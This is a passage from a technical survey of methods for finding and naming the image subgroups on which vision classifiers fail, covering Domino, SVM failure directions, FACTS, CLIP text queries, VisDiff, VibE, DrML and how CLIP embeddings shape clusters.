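The independence assumption leads Domino to separate different outcomes, even though a decent classifier's predictions depend heavily on the true labels. For example, suppose a cluster is half cars and half trucks, all classified correctly. If label and prediction were independent within the cluster, half the images should be errors, so the cluster describes the data badly. With γ = 1, each image's label and prediction together get a probability of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Splitting the cluster into cars and trucks raises this to 0.5, because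 each image has a 0.5 probability of belonging to the right half, where its label and prediction are certain. Domino separates correctly classified cars from cars mistaken for trucks for the same reason.

Domino fits the model by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between computing the probability that each image belongs to each slice and using those probabilities as weights to re-estimate every slice's centre, spread, labels and predictions. It stops when the likelihood no longer improves. This procedure can settle on different solutions depending on where it starts. Eyuboglu and colleagues first tried starting from k-means clusters, but the resulting slices mixed errors with correct predictions. They now start each slice with images almost entirely from one cell of the confusion matrix, such as the false positives. With two classes there are four cells, so each gets at least six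 of the 25 slices.

To see what γ does, consider one image and two equally common slices, A and B. Judged by its embedding alone, the image is 20 times likelier under B. The debugged model's prediction for it has a probability of 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, and its true label is equally likely in both. At γ = 1, the probability that the image belongs to A is

0.9 / (0.9 + 20 × 0.1) = 0.31.

At γ = 2, both prediction probabilities are squared:

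0.81 / (0.81 + 20 × 0.01) = 0.80.

So the image moves from B to A even though neither the image nor the prediction has changed. At γ = 0, the image's probability of belonging to A would be only 0.05.

Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10, which would make the embedding practically irrelevant in this example. But differences between embeddings are often much larger than a factor of 20. If each of 128 dimensions favored B by a factor of just 1.2, the combined factor would be about 14 billion, enough to outweigh the prediction even at γ = 10. The right γ therefore depends on the data, and Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering it when the slices seem incoherent and raising it when the debugged model does not underperform on them.

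The fitted slices include successes as well as failures, so Domino has to pick out the failures. It compares how often each class c occurs among a slice's labels (p_c) with how often it occurs among the slice's predictions (p̂_c), and keeps the slices with the largest total difference, Σ_c |p̂_c − p_c|. In a two-class problem, a slice consisting only of false positives scores 2, the maximum. A slice that is half false positives and half false negatives scores 0, even though every prediction in it is wrong. The score therefore works only if the slices already separate the different kinds of error.

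Using the errors to form a group also makes the debugged model's accuracy on that group misleading. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that returns only the misclassified 10% would make the classifier's accuracy on such photographs appear to be zero, because the group leaves out the many other images with the same theme. Before reporting an accuracy, a developer should collect images that fit the theme, whether or not the model classified them correctly.

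### Failure directions

A second way to use the errors is to look for a direction in the embedding space along which images become harder for the model being debugged. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) uses a classifier that labels faces as "old" or "young" as its running example. The training set had 24,812 old men but 6,203 old women, and the proportions were reversed for young people. The classifier came to rely on sex, so it often failed on old women and young men.

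For each class, Jain and colleagues train a linear support vector machine (SVM) on the CLIP embeddings of held-out images. The SVM doesn't predict age. It predicts whether the debugged model got the image right, by computing

h(x) = w · x + b,

where x is the embedding and training sets w and b. A positive value means "probably right" and a negative value "probably wrong". The boundary, where h(x) = 0, is a flat surface through the embedding space, and w points at right angles to it. Moving against w leads towards harder images. In the class "old", the images at the hard end were women and those at the easy end were men.

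Training chooses w and b to minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ_i max(0, 1 − c_i(w · x_i + b)),

where c_i is +1 if the debugged model was right about image i and −1 if it was wrong. The second term penalises images on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The first keeps the boundary as far as possible from the images on either side, and C sets the balance between the two. Jain and colleagues choose C by training on half the images and testing on the other half, then swapping the halves. They also give errors extra weight, because otherwise an SVM could do well by predicting that the debugged model is always right.

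How well the SVM predicts errors on images it hasn't seen shows how strong a class's failure pattern is, a check that clustering alone doesn't provide. If the SVM can't predict these errors, the class has no failure pattern that a flat boundary in CLIP's space can capture. When Jain and colleagues strengthened the link between age and sex in the training data, the SVM's score also rose.

The SVM's boundary is flat, so it can't isolate each misclassified image and instead flags whole regions of images that resemble the errors. Jain and colleagues also tested a model that detects pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in X-rays. Among X-rays of patients without the condition, the model was wrong on 13%, but the SVM flagged 28%. Many of the flagged X-rays were taken from front to back, which hospitals do when a patient is too ill to stand. These X-rays made up 38% of the class, 55% of the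 model's errors and 60% of the flagged group. The flagged group therefore had a slightly clearer theme than the errors, although 40% of its images weren't taken this way.

Jain and colleagues prefer CLIP's embeddings to the debugged model's own features because a model may memorise its rare training examples. It might then represent the few old women in its training set quite differently from old women it has never seen. Konforti and colleagues object that an outside model such as CLIP has no connection to the debugged model's internal logic, so an explanation based on it may be wrong. CLIP's embeddings may separate the failures by something that the debugged model doesn't use.

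A single direction also limits each class to one failure pattern. *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that was right on 55% of aquatic mammals overall but only 34% of beavers and 37% of whales. The SVM found a direction towards the easy dolphins and otters, but the opposite direction represented neither beavers nor whales well. The paper's method uses partial least squares, which finds the direction in CLIP's space that varies most closely with signals such as the debugged model's loss. It then removes what that direction explains and searches for the next one. The method assigns each image to the direction on which it scores highest, and the debugged model's accuracy on held-out images shows which groups it handles poorly.

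### FACTS: strengthen the shortcut, then cluster

Domino and the SVM learn from the debugged model's errors, but a model can rely on a shortcut without making many errors. Suppose most training photographs of aeroplanes show the sky, and most photographs of chickens show the ground. A large network may learn to use the background and still classify many chickens in the air correctly, because it has also learned something about chickens or has memorised the exceptions. Only part of the subgroup where the shortcut fails then shows up as errors.

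FACTS (First Amplify Correlations and Then Slice) deals with this by training a second model that relies on the shortcut more heavily. It uses strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to push the network towards a simple rule. If the background is easier to learn than the object, that rule will be "sky means aeroplane". In one test, the gap in training accuracy between images that fitted the shortcut and images that contradicted it was 0.1 percentage points for an ordinary model and 23 points for the amplified model.

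Yenamandra and colleagues choose the penalty without using subgroup labels. They try several values and measure how much the model's probability for the correct class varies within each class. A model that depends on the shortcut will give the correct class a high probability for some chickens and a low probability for others, so they choose the penalty with the largest average variance.

The second stage clusters each class separately, with a mixture model much like Domino's:

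ℓ = Σ_i log Σ_j P(j) · P(z_i | j) · P(b_i | j)^α.

Here z_i is again the CLIP embedding, b_i is the amplified model's raw scores for all the classes, and α serves the same purpose as γ. The raw scores contain more information than Domino's single predicted label. They can show that the amplified model nearly classified a chicken as an aeroplane, even if "chicken" scored slightly higher. The CLIP embeddings help separate chickens in the air from, say, chickens in water, which the amplified model might misclassify for similar reasons.

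A FACTS cluster is evidence of a shortcut in the training data, but the debugged model may still classify the cluster's images correctly. Yenamandra and colleagues show images that contradict the shortcut but that the ordinary model classifies correctly, using features of the object itself. A developer therefore has to measure the debugged model's accuracy on each cluster before calling it an error slice. FACTS also needs the training data and several rounds of training, whereas Domino needs only the held-out images, their labels and the debugged model's predictions. FACTS searches only for failures due to shortcuts, and it assumes that no image contains more than one shortcut.

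### Subgroups made by text query

CLIP also lets a developer create a subgroup without clustering. The developer types a phrase such as "a photo taken in snow", CLIP's text encoder embeds it, and the program ranks all the images by their cosine similarity to the phrase. The images above a cut-off form the subgroup. The debugged model's errors don't affect which images are selected, so its accuracy on the subgroup isn't subject to the zebra problem. Unlike k-means clusters, these subgroups can overlap.

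Somebody has to think of a phrase before they can search for it. Clusters can reveal themes that nobody had in mind, and queries can then test those themes across the whole dataset. In the VibE session with the object detector, the engineer followed up the fruit cluster by searching for "fruit in market". The results included 77 of the cluster's 109 images. On the other 32, the detector's average score did not differ significantly from its score on the whole dataset, so the engineer concluded that the market scenes were mainly responsible for the poor result. However, with only 32 images, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

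The cut-off affects the group's size, how well its members fit the phrase, and the accuracy the developer measures. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 photographs includes 50 taken in snow, and a classifier correctly classifies half of those and 90% of the rest. The table shows what a developer might find at different cut-offs.

| Images kept | Taken in snow | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 50% |
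| 50 | 40 | 58% |
| 200 | 50 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 88% |

A strict cut-off gives a pure group, but with 20 images the margin of error on accuracy is about 22 percentage points either way. A loose cut-off gives a more precise accuracy estimate, but most of the images in the group don't show snow. Jain and colleagues therefore plotted accuracy against the number of images kept, using the phrases that their SVMs had linked to hard and easy images. Accuracy was lower on the images closest to the hard phrases.

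A developer can set the cut-off as a number of images or as a minimum similarity. Asking for the top 50 always returns 50 images, even if none of the images in the dataset show snow. A minimum similarity can return an empty group, but a value that suits one phrase may be too strict or too loose for another, because cosine similarities between images and texts have no fixed scale. VibE lets users adjust the threshold while they look at the results. The engineer with the fruit photographs did so to exclude market scenes with other kinds of fruit. This can make the group purer, but it also lets the person looking at the images influence which ones count as evidence.

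## How does a subgroup get its name?

Naming a subgroup means finding a phrase that describes a given set of images, which is the reverse of searching for images with a text query. Programs either pick the phrase from a prepared list or caption the images and summarise the captions.

### Matching a slice to a list of phrases

Domino picks its names from a list, and Eyuboglu and colleagues made a separate list for each kind of data. For celebrity portraits, they wrote thirty templates, such as "a photo of a ... woman", and used the language model BERT to fill in the blanks. This gave 100,000 phrases, and they kept the 10,000 that BERT scored as most probable. For ImageNet, they combined "a photo of" with each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. The medical lists came from doctors' reports and contained 159,830 texts for chest X-rays and 41,258 for EEG recordings.

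Domino then computes the slice's prototype, which is its mean embedding. Each image counts in proportion to its probability of belonging to the slice. A slice of cars in snow will probably match "car" best, which the developer already knows, so Domino subtracts the prototype of the slice's most common class. The name is the phrase whose embedding t has the largest dot product with what remains:

name = the phrase that maximises t · (z̄_slice − z̄_class).

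The subtraction also deals with part of the modality gap. Suppose every image embedding is the sum of an offset g, which all images share, and a part u_i that is particular to the image. The weights in each mean add up to 1, so g appears exactly once in both prototypes and cancels:

z̄_slice − z̄_class = (g + ū_slice) − (g + ū_class) = ū_slice − ū_class.

Without the subtraction, every phrase's score would include t · g, which doesn't depend on the slice but differs from phrase to phrase. Suppose the features of the snowy photographs contribute 0.10 to the score of "snow" and 0.05 to that of "rain", while the offset contributes −0.20 and −0.12. The totals are −0.10 and −0.07, so the program would return "rain". Subtracting the offset leaves 0.10 and 0.05, so it returns "snow". An offset shared by all the texts doesn't change the ranking, because it adds the same amount to every phrase's score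 for a given slice.

The subtraction can't remove an offset that varies between images. If the slice's images lie further along the gap direction than the rest of their class, some of that difference remains and favours phrases that also lie further along that direction. If a slice mixes classes, such as 60% typical cars and 40% typical trucks, subtracting the car prototype leaves 0.4 × (z̄_truck − z̄_car), and the program is likely to name the slice "truck". The remainder also contains any other average difference between the slice and its class. If most of the cars in the snow are red, "red" may score higher than "snow", even if colour has no effect on the debugged model.

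### How often the right name comes first

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the names on natural images, using slices they had set up so that they knew the correct name for each. A rare slice is a subclass with few training examples. A correlation slice contains the examples that break a link between the label and some other attribute, such as people with glasses but no necktie. In a noisy-label slice, the training labels are wrong more often than elsewhere. They counted a name as correct if it was the slice's own name or a synonym.

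| Kind of slice | Right name ranked first | Right name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Noisy label | 39.0% | 48.7% |

A random choice from thousands of phrases would almost never be right, so the embeddings do contain useful information about the slice. But the top name was wrong more than half the time, and in over 40% of cases none of the ten names was right. Some of these failures may come from the grouping step, since a slice that contains the wrong images can't yield the right name. The test was also fairly easy, because slices defined by existing labels tend to have short, common names. A slice like "raindrops on the lens at dusk" would be harder to name from a list of single words.

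For medical data, Eyuboglu and colleagues give examples instead of success rates. In three tests with seizure detectors that did worse on young patients, Domino returned fragments of reports that mentioned young age.

### Captions instead of a list

*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) argues that a fixed vocabulary limits a method to weaknesses somebody has already thought of. Its method, Bias-to-Text, captions the images of one class that the debugged model misclassified and extracts the keywords the captions share. CLIP then scores each keyword by its average cosine similarity to the misclassified images minus its average similarity to the correctly classified ones. This score equals the dot product of the keyword's embedding with the difference between the two groups' prototypes, so an offset shared by all the image embeddings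 cancels here as well.

The score filters out words that fit the whole class. One test used Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land backgrounds, in which most training images of waterbirds show water. For the waterbirds that the classifier got wrong, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 and "bird" scored −0.09. These scores must have been scaled up, presumably by 100, because two cosines can't differ by more than 2. Kim and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the classifier's accuracy on images that match the keyword. This is weaker support than it seems, because their accuracy measure uses the same similarities on the same images, so the two numbers would be strongly correlated anyway.

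BLIP can both caption the images and score the keywords in this method. The default captioner is ClipCap, which takes 0.13 seconds per image compared with BLIP's 0.20. When Kim and colleagues compared five captioners, all of them produced the main keywords, such as "man" for misclassified blond celebrities and "forest" for waterbirds. However, only ClipCap produced "rainforest", and it missed "ocean", which BLIP and two other models found for landbirds. Scoring the keywords with BLIP instead of CLIP gave much the same ranking.

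A language model can also propose whole phrases based on the captions. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces VisDiff, a system that compares two sets of images. It captions 20 random images from each set with BLIP-2, and GPT-4 proposes differences between the two lists of captions. VisDiff repeats this with new samples, then uses CLIP to check every proposal against all the images in both sets.

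Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on 150 pairs of image sets from a web search, at three levels of difficulty. An easy pair might contrast dogs with cats, both playing in a park, while a hard pair might contrast people doing yoga with people meditating, both in the mountains. The top description scored 88% on the easy pairs, 75% on the medium ones and 61% on the hard ones. Counting the best of the top five descriptions raised the scores to 99%, 86% and 80%. GPT-4 graded the descriptions, with half credit for partial matches, and its grades had a correlation of 0.80 with the average grades of four people.

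These sets were pure, but a cluster from a real debugging session usually contains some images that don't belong. Dunlap and colleagues therefore swapped images between the two sets in the hard pairs. With about 30% swapped, the score for the top description fell from 63% to 49%, so the method can tolerate a fairly messy cluster.

They also tried a method without captions, in which they subtracted one set's mean embedding from the other's and had BLIP-2 put the result into words. This scored 68% on a separate collection in which most pairs contrasted ordinary photographs with versions in another style or setting, but only 12% on the hard pairs. They argue that subtraction works when one set has something the other lacks. For example, "clipart of an image" minus "an image" leaves "clipart", but "cat" minus "dog" has no clear meaning. Domino's subtraction should therefore work better for a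 slice of cars in snow than for a slice containing a different type of car.

To find a model's weaknesses, a developer can use VisDiff to compare the images the model misclassified with those it classified correctly. For two ImageNet classifiers, VisDiff's top descriptions of the errors concerned people interacting with objects and objects made to look human. Dunlap and colleagues checked this with a person detector and found that both classifiers were slightly less accurate on images with people. One classifier was right on 67.2% of images with people and 70.0% of those without, and the other on 68.8% and 72.3%.

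### Ranking the candidates

VibE adapts this approach to single clusters. It captions the images with LLaVA-NeXT, a later model that writes more detailed descriptions. LLaVA-NeXT can run on the developer's own computers, so the images don't have to be sent to an outside company. GPT-4 then summarises the captions in up to 15 words. If there are too many captions for GPT-4 to read at once, VibE uses only the captions of the images nearest the cluster's centre.

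A summary describes what the cluster contains, which may not be what causes the errors. VibE also gives GPT-4 the captions of the ten worst and ten best images in the cluster, ranked by how well the model being debugged performs on them, and asks for ten short concepts that are more likely to apply to the worst. In the session on 3D objects, one of these was "objects with holes or cutouts". The engineer narrowed it to "plant container with hole" and found that such containers accounted for the cluster's poor average. The comparison only works if the cluster has both good and bad results. If the model does badly on every image, the summary is the best available clue to the cause.

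VibE ranks the ten concepts by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for the pneumothorax classifiers. CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the concept and each of the 20 images. The AUROC is the share of all pairs of one bad image and one good image in which the bad image has the higher similarity, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = (1 / (n_bad · n_good)) Σ_i Σ_j [ 1 if s_i > s_j, ½ if s_i = s_j, 0 otherwise ],

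where s_i is the similarity for bad image i and s_j the similarity for good image j.

Suppose a concept's similarities are 0.24, 0.22 and 0.19 for three bad images and 0.20, 0.17 and 0.16 for three good ones. The bad image has the higher similarity in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. With a cut-off of 0.5, the concept would count as present in none of the six images. Such low values are normal for CLIP. Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) found an average of only about 0.17 between their images and sentences in *What could go wrong?*. A lower cut-off would have to differ from phrase to phrase, as with text queries. The AUROC needs no cut-off because it depends only on how the images rank for each phrase.

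VisDiff also ranks descriptions by AUROC, using CLIP's similarities. Dunlap and colleagues compared this with asking LLaVA-1.5 a yes-or-no question about each image. With the same proposals, the top description for the hard pairs scored 61% with CLIP and 38% with LLaVA-1.5. They attribute the difference to CLIP's continuous score, which makes finer distinctions than a yes-or-no answer. CLIP also needs much less computation, since checking 30 phrases against 10,000 images takes 10,030 embeddings rather than 300,000 questions.

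However, a high AUROC from 20 images is weak evidence. If a concept has nothing to do with the errors, its AUROC will still vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.13, and the best of ten such concepts will average about 0.7. GPT-4 has also read the captions of these images, which makes a good fit more likely. VisDiff reduces the first problem by scoring each phrase on all the images and discarding those whose difference isn't statistically significant. VibE leaves the developer to search for the concept in the rest of the dataset.

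### Comparing hard images with similar easy ones

Csurka and colleagues, who work at Naver Labs, a company research laboratory, also contrast failures with successes, but they cluster the two separately. They first divide the images into hard and easy ones according to the debugged model's confidence, so they don't need labels. For each hard cluster, they find the nearest easy cluster in CLIP's space and look for sentences that fit the hard one better. Two clusters that lie close together probably have similar content, so whatever distinguishes them may explain the difficulty. In one version, the score of a sentence s is

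s · c_hard − s · c_easy = s · (c_hard − c_easy),

where c_hard and c_easy are the two prototypes. This is Domino's formula with the nearest easy cluster in place of the class.

They tested the idea on a model that labels every pixel of a street scene and was trained only on daylight images in clear weather. For each hard cluster, they chose three sentences and checked whether the model did worse on the images each sentence described. The table compares the share of sentences that passed this check with the share for a simpler method, which chooses the sentences closest to the hard cluster.

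| Test images | Closest sentences | Sentences chosen by contrast |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC (bad weather and darkness) | 44% | 31% |
| IDD (roads in India) | 2% | 22% |
| WD2 (varied difficult scenes) | 40% | 71% |

On the Indian roads, the closest sentences applied to 72% of the images in their clusters, but almost none described a weakness. An accurate description of a cluster may therefore fail to explain the model's errors. Contrasting can also go wrong, as it did on ACDC. The model performed worse in the dark, but the nearest easy clusters also contained night scenes, so the comparison removed "taken at night". It often left "fog" or "rain", which were true of the images but didn't lower the model's performance enough to count as weaknesses. Contrasting also gave slightly worse results on ImageNet. A developer would do well to look at both the closest sentences and the contrasted ones.

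The clustering matters too. When Csurka and colleagues compared all the hard images from the Indian roads with all the easy ones, the results were very poor, probably because so many causes were mixed together.

### Testing a classifier with text alone

*Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) introduces DrML, which, unlike the methods above, needs no images of the failure. It works on classifiers that take CLIP embeddings as input. Since CLIP embeds text and images in the same space, a developer can give the classifier the embedding of "a photo of a gull in a forest" and see whether it still predicts "waterbird". The developer can combine attributes from a list into many such sentences to test kinds of input that appear in no dataset. Each subgroup has a name from the start because the developer tests it by describing it.

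A text can stand in for an image if the gap between matching images and texts is the same vector g for every pair and the classifier isn't sensitive to that vector. For a linear classifier with weights w, an image embedding x = y + g gives

w · x + b = w · y + w · g + b,

where y is the embedding of the matching text. If w is at right angles to g, then w · g = 0 and the image and the text get the same score. Zhang and colleagues prove that a common form of training produces such weights if g is at right angles to the directions in which the images vary and the images are centred on zero apart from g. A component of w along g would add the same amount to every image's score. It can't help to tell images apart, and the training penalises large weights. Alternatively, a developer can subtract the mean image embedding from the images and the mean text embedding from the texts, which removes a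 constant gap entirely.

In practice, the gap between image and text embeddings is only roughly constant. Zhang and colleagues found that, for COCO's photographs and captions, the average gap for each class of object pointed in nearly the same direction as the overall gap (a mean cosine of 0.94). For single pairs, the mean cosine was only 0.70. This variation between pairs may be one reason DrML works better with many sentences per subgroup than with one. On a measure that combines missed objects and false alarms, a classifier scored 67.9% on the images and 54.3% on their captions. Centring the image and text embeddings separately raised the caption score to 61.7%.

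On Waterbirds, the text test predicted 32.6% accuracy for waterbirds on land, and the actual accuracy was 32.3%. The test was much less reliable for a classifier of simple shapes trained only on orange triangles and green squares. It correctly predicted that green triangles and orange squares would cause errors, but it also predicted 50% accuracy on pink triangles and 57% on red ones, when accuracy on the actual images was 98.6% and 99.5%. Zhang and colleagues count the pink triangles among their correct discoveries, but their own image results contradict this. If a failure appears only in text, it is therefore worth collecting or making some images to test it. The method also has trouble with features that are hard to put into words, such as texture or the angle of an object.

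### How names go wrong

A program that picks the best phrase from a list will return one even if none fits. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022), which introduces an interactive testing tool called AdaVision, lists the names that Domino gave to slices of six ImageNet classes. One was "a photo of setup by banana". Others, such as "a photo of munitions and broom", were grammatical but so odd that a search of LAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, found no related pictures. BERT had filled in the templates for these phrases based on text alone, so the list contained many phrases for things that nobody photographs.

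The list also determines how specific a name can be. Csurka and colleagues named the same clusters from different lists. For a group of night scenes, a list of object classes gave "streetlight", while a list they wrote with driving conditions in mind gave "taken at night". With one of their methods, 10% of the sentences from the first list described a real weakness, compared with 71% from the second. A longer list written by a language model did about as well (78%), but it contained many near-duplicates, such as "enigmatic night" and "mesmerizing moonlight", which can fill a short list of results.

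Captions are less likely to be nonsense, but they are often vague. One of VibE's summaries was "people in various clothing", which gives a developer nothing to test. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) traces a similar weakness in VisDiff to BLIP-2's generic captions. It replaces them with a structured description of each whole set, which produced better descriptions of the differences in five of the six cases it compares. *Clarify* (2024) also reports problems with Bias-to-Text's keywords on several ImageNet classes.

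If the captions leave out the cause of the errors, the language model can't propose it and CLIP never scores it. Kim and colleagues warn that captioners trained on web data may write uninformative captions for medical and satellite images. A captioner that describes every X-ray as "an X-ray of a chest" would not mention the missing chest drain. Giving the images directly to a multimodal model avoids captioning. When Dunlap and colleagues tried this with GPT-4V, it did better than captions on the easy pairs (95% against 88%) and slightly worse on the hard ones (57% against 61%). They had to fit 40 images into one grid, which lost detail, so the result may not hold for newer models that can take many separate images.

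A caption can also describe the effect of a problem without naming the problem. When Kim and colleagues applied Bias-to-Text to images with artificial frost, one of the keywords was "window", because the images looked like photographs taken through a frosted window. A developer who took the word literally might collect more photographs of windows. In another case, the keyword "bee" came up for misclassified images labeled "fly". Those images did show bees, so the dataset's labels were wrong.

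In the VibE session on faces, the summary of the worst cluster mentioned people wearing headscarves and glasses. The engineer looked at the images and saw that most showed the same woman, in different headscarves, giving speeches at different events. Since each caption describes one image, a summary of captions can easily leave out that the images show the same person. The name was still useful, because a search for "headscarf, hat" across the whole dataset found other faces that the model reconstructed badly.

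## What kind of similarity do the subgroups reflect?

The images in the fruit cluster from the VibE session shared objects and a setting, while those in the face cluster mostly showed one woman. CLIP can also place images close together because they share a visual style, contain written words or feature characters from the same film series. The cosine similarity between two embeddings combines all these kinds of similarity into one number, and a clustering algorithm uses only these numbers.

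Suppose the embedding space has separate directions for dogs, cars, snow and beaches, all at right angles. The encoder gives the object in a photograph a weight of 0.8 and the setting a weight of 0.6, so every embedding has length 1. A dog in snow and a dog on a beach then have a cosine similarity of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while a dog in snow and a car in snow have a cosine similarity of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Clustering will therefore tend to group the photographs by object. If the two weights were swapped, it would tend to group them by setting. Real embeddings are much less tidy, but Schrodi and colleagues found that most CLIP-type models favour objects over attributes, so the main object probably influences most clusters more than the setting does.

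### Words inside the picture

Images with very different subjects can be grouped together because they contain written text. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, used k-means to sort the nearly 2 billion images of LAION-2B into 4,000 clusters by their CLIP embeddings. A text-detection program found text in 54.6% of the images. In the clusters with the most text, the images that CLIP matched best with their captions included posters, book covers, advertisements, television screenshots and presentation slides. Such images also tend to have a flat, graphic layout, so the clusters alone don't prove that the words brought them together.

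Lin and colleagues therefore painted over the text and compared the images with their captions again. The average cosine similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over areas matching the text regions of other images lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the fall came from losing the words rather than from damage to the picture. At CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, the difference between 0.326 and 0.297 changes a caption's weight by a factor of about 17. The captions' embeddings stayed the same, so the images' embeddings must have moved. However, the test compared images only with captions, so it didn't measure how much the distances between images changed.

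CLIP learns to recognize printed text because web captions often repeat the words in the picture. Among the images with text, 61% had a caption that shared at least one word with that text, and matching those words is an easy way to find the right caption. Lin and colleagues tested the effect of this overlap by training several small models on 3 million image-caption pairs each. A model trained on images without text classified 22.8% of ImageNet correctly. Accuracy was 7.1% when every training image contained text, and 1.2% when every word of every caption also appeared in the picture.

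How strongly text in an image affects its embedding also depends on the encoder. The researchers printed single words on a blank background and compared these images with the same words as text input. The average cosine similarity was 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP, a version trained on LAION-2B, but only 0.163 for a model they had trained on images in which their program found no text. A developer who suspects that text is shaping the clusters could embed the images again with such a model and check whether the same clusters appear. The researchers' model classifies fewer ImageNet images correctly than OpenAI's CLIP (52.6% against 63.3%), although it was also trained on only about a quarter as much data.

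### Characters and visual style

Internet memes are a good test of whether CLIP groups images by appearance or meaning. A meme usually consists of a familiar picture, called the template, and text that users add. In *Social Meme-ing*, Zhou, Jurgens and Bamman (2023) collected 27.9 million images from Reddit meme communities and tried to group the templates by what people use them to express. Two templates that both express a preference for one thing over another should end up together even if they look nothing alike.

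They compared several embeddings. One came from the language model RoBERTa, which learned only from the text that users had added. Another came from CLIP, after further training to match each template with such text. This training should have pushed CLIP towards what the memes express. People then looked at pairs of templates from the same cluster and judged whether the two could serve the same purpose and whether they looked alike, for instance because they shared characters or an art style. The overall score was

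(p_s − p_v) / (1 − p_v),

where p_s is the share of pairs with the same purpose and p_v the share that looked alike. A negative score means that more pairs looked alike than shared a purpose. RoBERTa scored 0.44 and CLIP −0.09.

In one cluster from the CLIP-based embeddings, almost every template contained characters from *Star Wars*, but people used the templates to express different things. The cluster scored −2.08, which is possible only if the judges found at least two-thirds of the pairs visually similar. RoBERTa put many templates for making declarations into one large cluster, and adding CLIP's features split them into several clusters that differed in style.

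The *Star Wars* cluster is an extreme case. The overall difference in visual similarity was not large, with about 68% of CLIP's pairs looking alike compared with 61% of RoBERTa's, as calculated from the overall scores. The gap in meaning was wider, with 65% of CLIP's pairs having the same purpose compared with 78% of RoBERTa's. If a content filter misreads sarcasm, its errors might therefore be scattered across many CLIP clusters, each with a clear visual theme unrelated to sarcasm.

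### Splitting an embedding into named parts

A cluster's images may share several things at once, and a single name can hide this. Some researchers therefore break CLIP's embeddings down into concepts. A well-known method comes from *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024). It starts with a fixed vocabulary and tries to rebuild each image embedding from the text embeddings of a few words. As *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) sets it out, the method looks for the list of weights c that minimises

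‖a − Dc‖² + λ‖c‖₁,

where a is the image embedding and the columns of D are the text embeddings of the vocabulary. The first term measures how badly the weighted words rebuild the image embedding. The second adds up the sizes of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. A photograph might come out as mostly "dog", with some "snow" and a little "sled". To describe a subgroup, a developer could average these weights over its members and compare them with the averages for the other images.

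A concept matters for clustering when its weight varies between images. If "photograph" has the same large weight in every image, it makes all the images more alike but doesn't help separate them into groups. The weights also depend on the vocabulary. Without the word "sled", the method has to represent that part of the image with other words or leave it out.

Sparse autoencoders learn the parts from data instead. According to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), they expand an embedding into a list of numbers from twice to more than 100 times its original length, then rebuild the embedding from that list. Training keeps most of the numbers at zero for any one input, so that each position in the list ideally stands for a single concept. Expanding a 512-number embedding eightfold would give 4,096 positions. The positions have no names, so researchers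 usually collect images or texts that activate a position and ask a language model what they have in common. This approach has the naming problems described in the previous section.

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains CLIP to produce sparse features. These features respond to text as well as images, so the paper names each one after the vocabulary words that activate it most. The images that most strongly activated the "dog" and "cat" features included realistic photographs, abstract logos and written words. Standard CLIP may group such images differently, but if it also treats a logo of a dog as similar to a photograph of one, a "dog" cluster could combine photographs that a classifier handles well with logos that it handles poorly.

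### Broad categories and fine distinctions

Principal component analysis shows more directly what varies, because it ranks directions (the components) by how much the embeddings vary along them. The average squared difference between two randomly chosen embeddings along any direction is twice the variance in that direction, so a direction with ten times the variance of another contributes ten times as much to the average squared distance. K-means is designed to keep squared distances small within clusters.

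Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026), in *LiteEmbed*, analysed CLIP's text embeddings for animals, vehicles and food. Along the first component, a British Shorthair cat was much further from an SUV than a Maine Coon cat was from a Bengal cat. Along the fourth component, distances between broad categories shrank and differences between breeds became more prominent. They conclude that high-variance directions encode broad categories and low-variance directions encode finer distinctions. Their evidence concerns text embeddings, so it doesn't establish that image embeddings have the same structure.

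If they do, k-means will find broad categories more easily than fine ones. If a classifier fails on one breed of cat, its errors could then be spread across several cat clusters. Clustering each class separately, as GEORGE does, would reduce the problem.

Another remedy is to cluster with words as well as images. *Image Clustering with External Guidance* (Li, Hu et al., 2024) gives the example of corgis and Shiba Inus, which look similar but have different names. Its method first sorts the images into clusters of about 300 images each and finds the dictionary nouns that best fit each cluster. For each image, it then appends a weighted average of the closest noun embeddings to the image embedding, and clusters again. Even without further training, this produced much better clusters than k-means on the image embeddings alone.

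*Hierarchical Semantic Alignment for Image Clustering* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds captions as well as nouns. In its example, the embeddings of a robin and a linnet have a cosine similarity of 0.73. Adding nouns reduces it to 0.64, adding captions to 0.56, and adding both to 0.35. A lower similarity is useful only if two photographs of robins remain close, which can't be judged from a single pair. But across ImageNet, the method improved clustering accuracy by 4.2% over the best earlier method that needed no training. Such benchmarks count a cluster as correct if it matches the object labels, so a developer looking for failures in poor light may gain nothing from a method that gives the object's name more influence.

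### Does training constrain the distance between two images?

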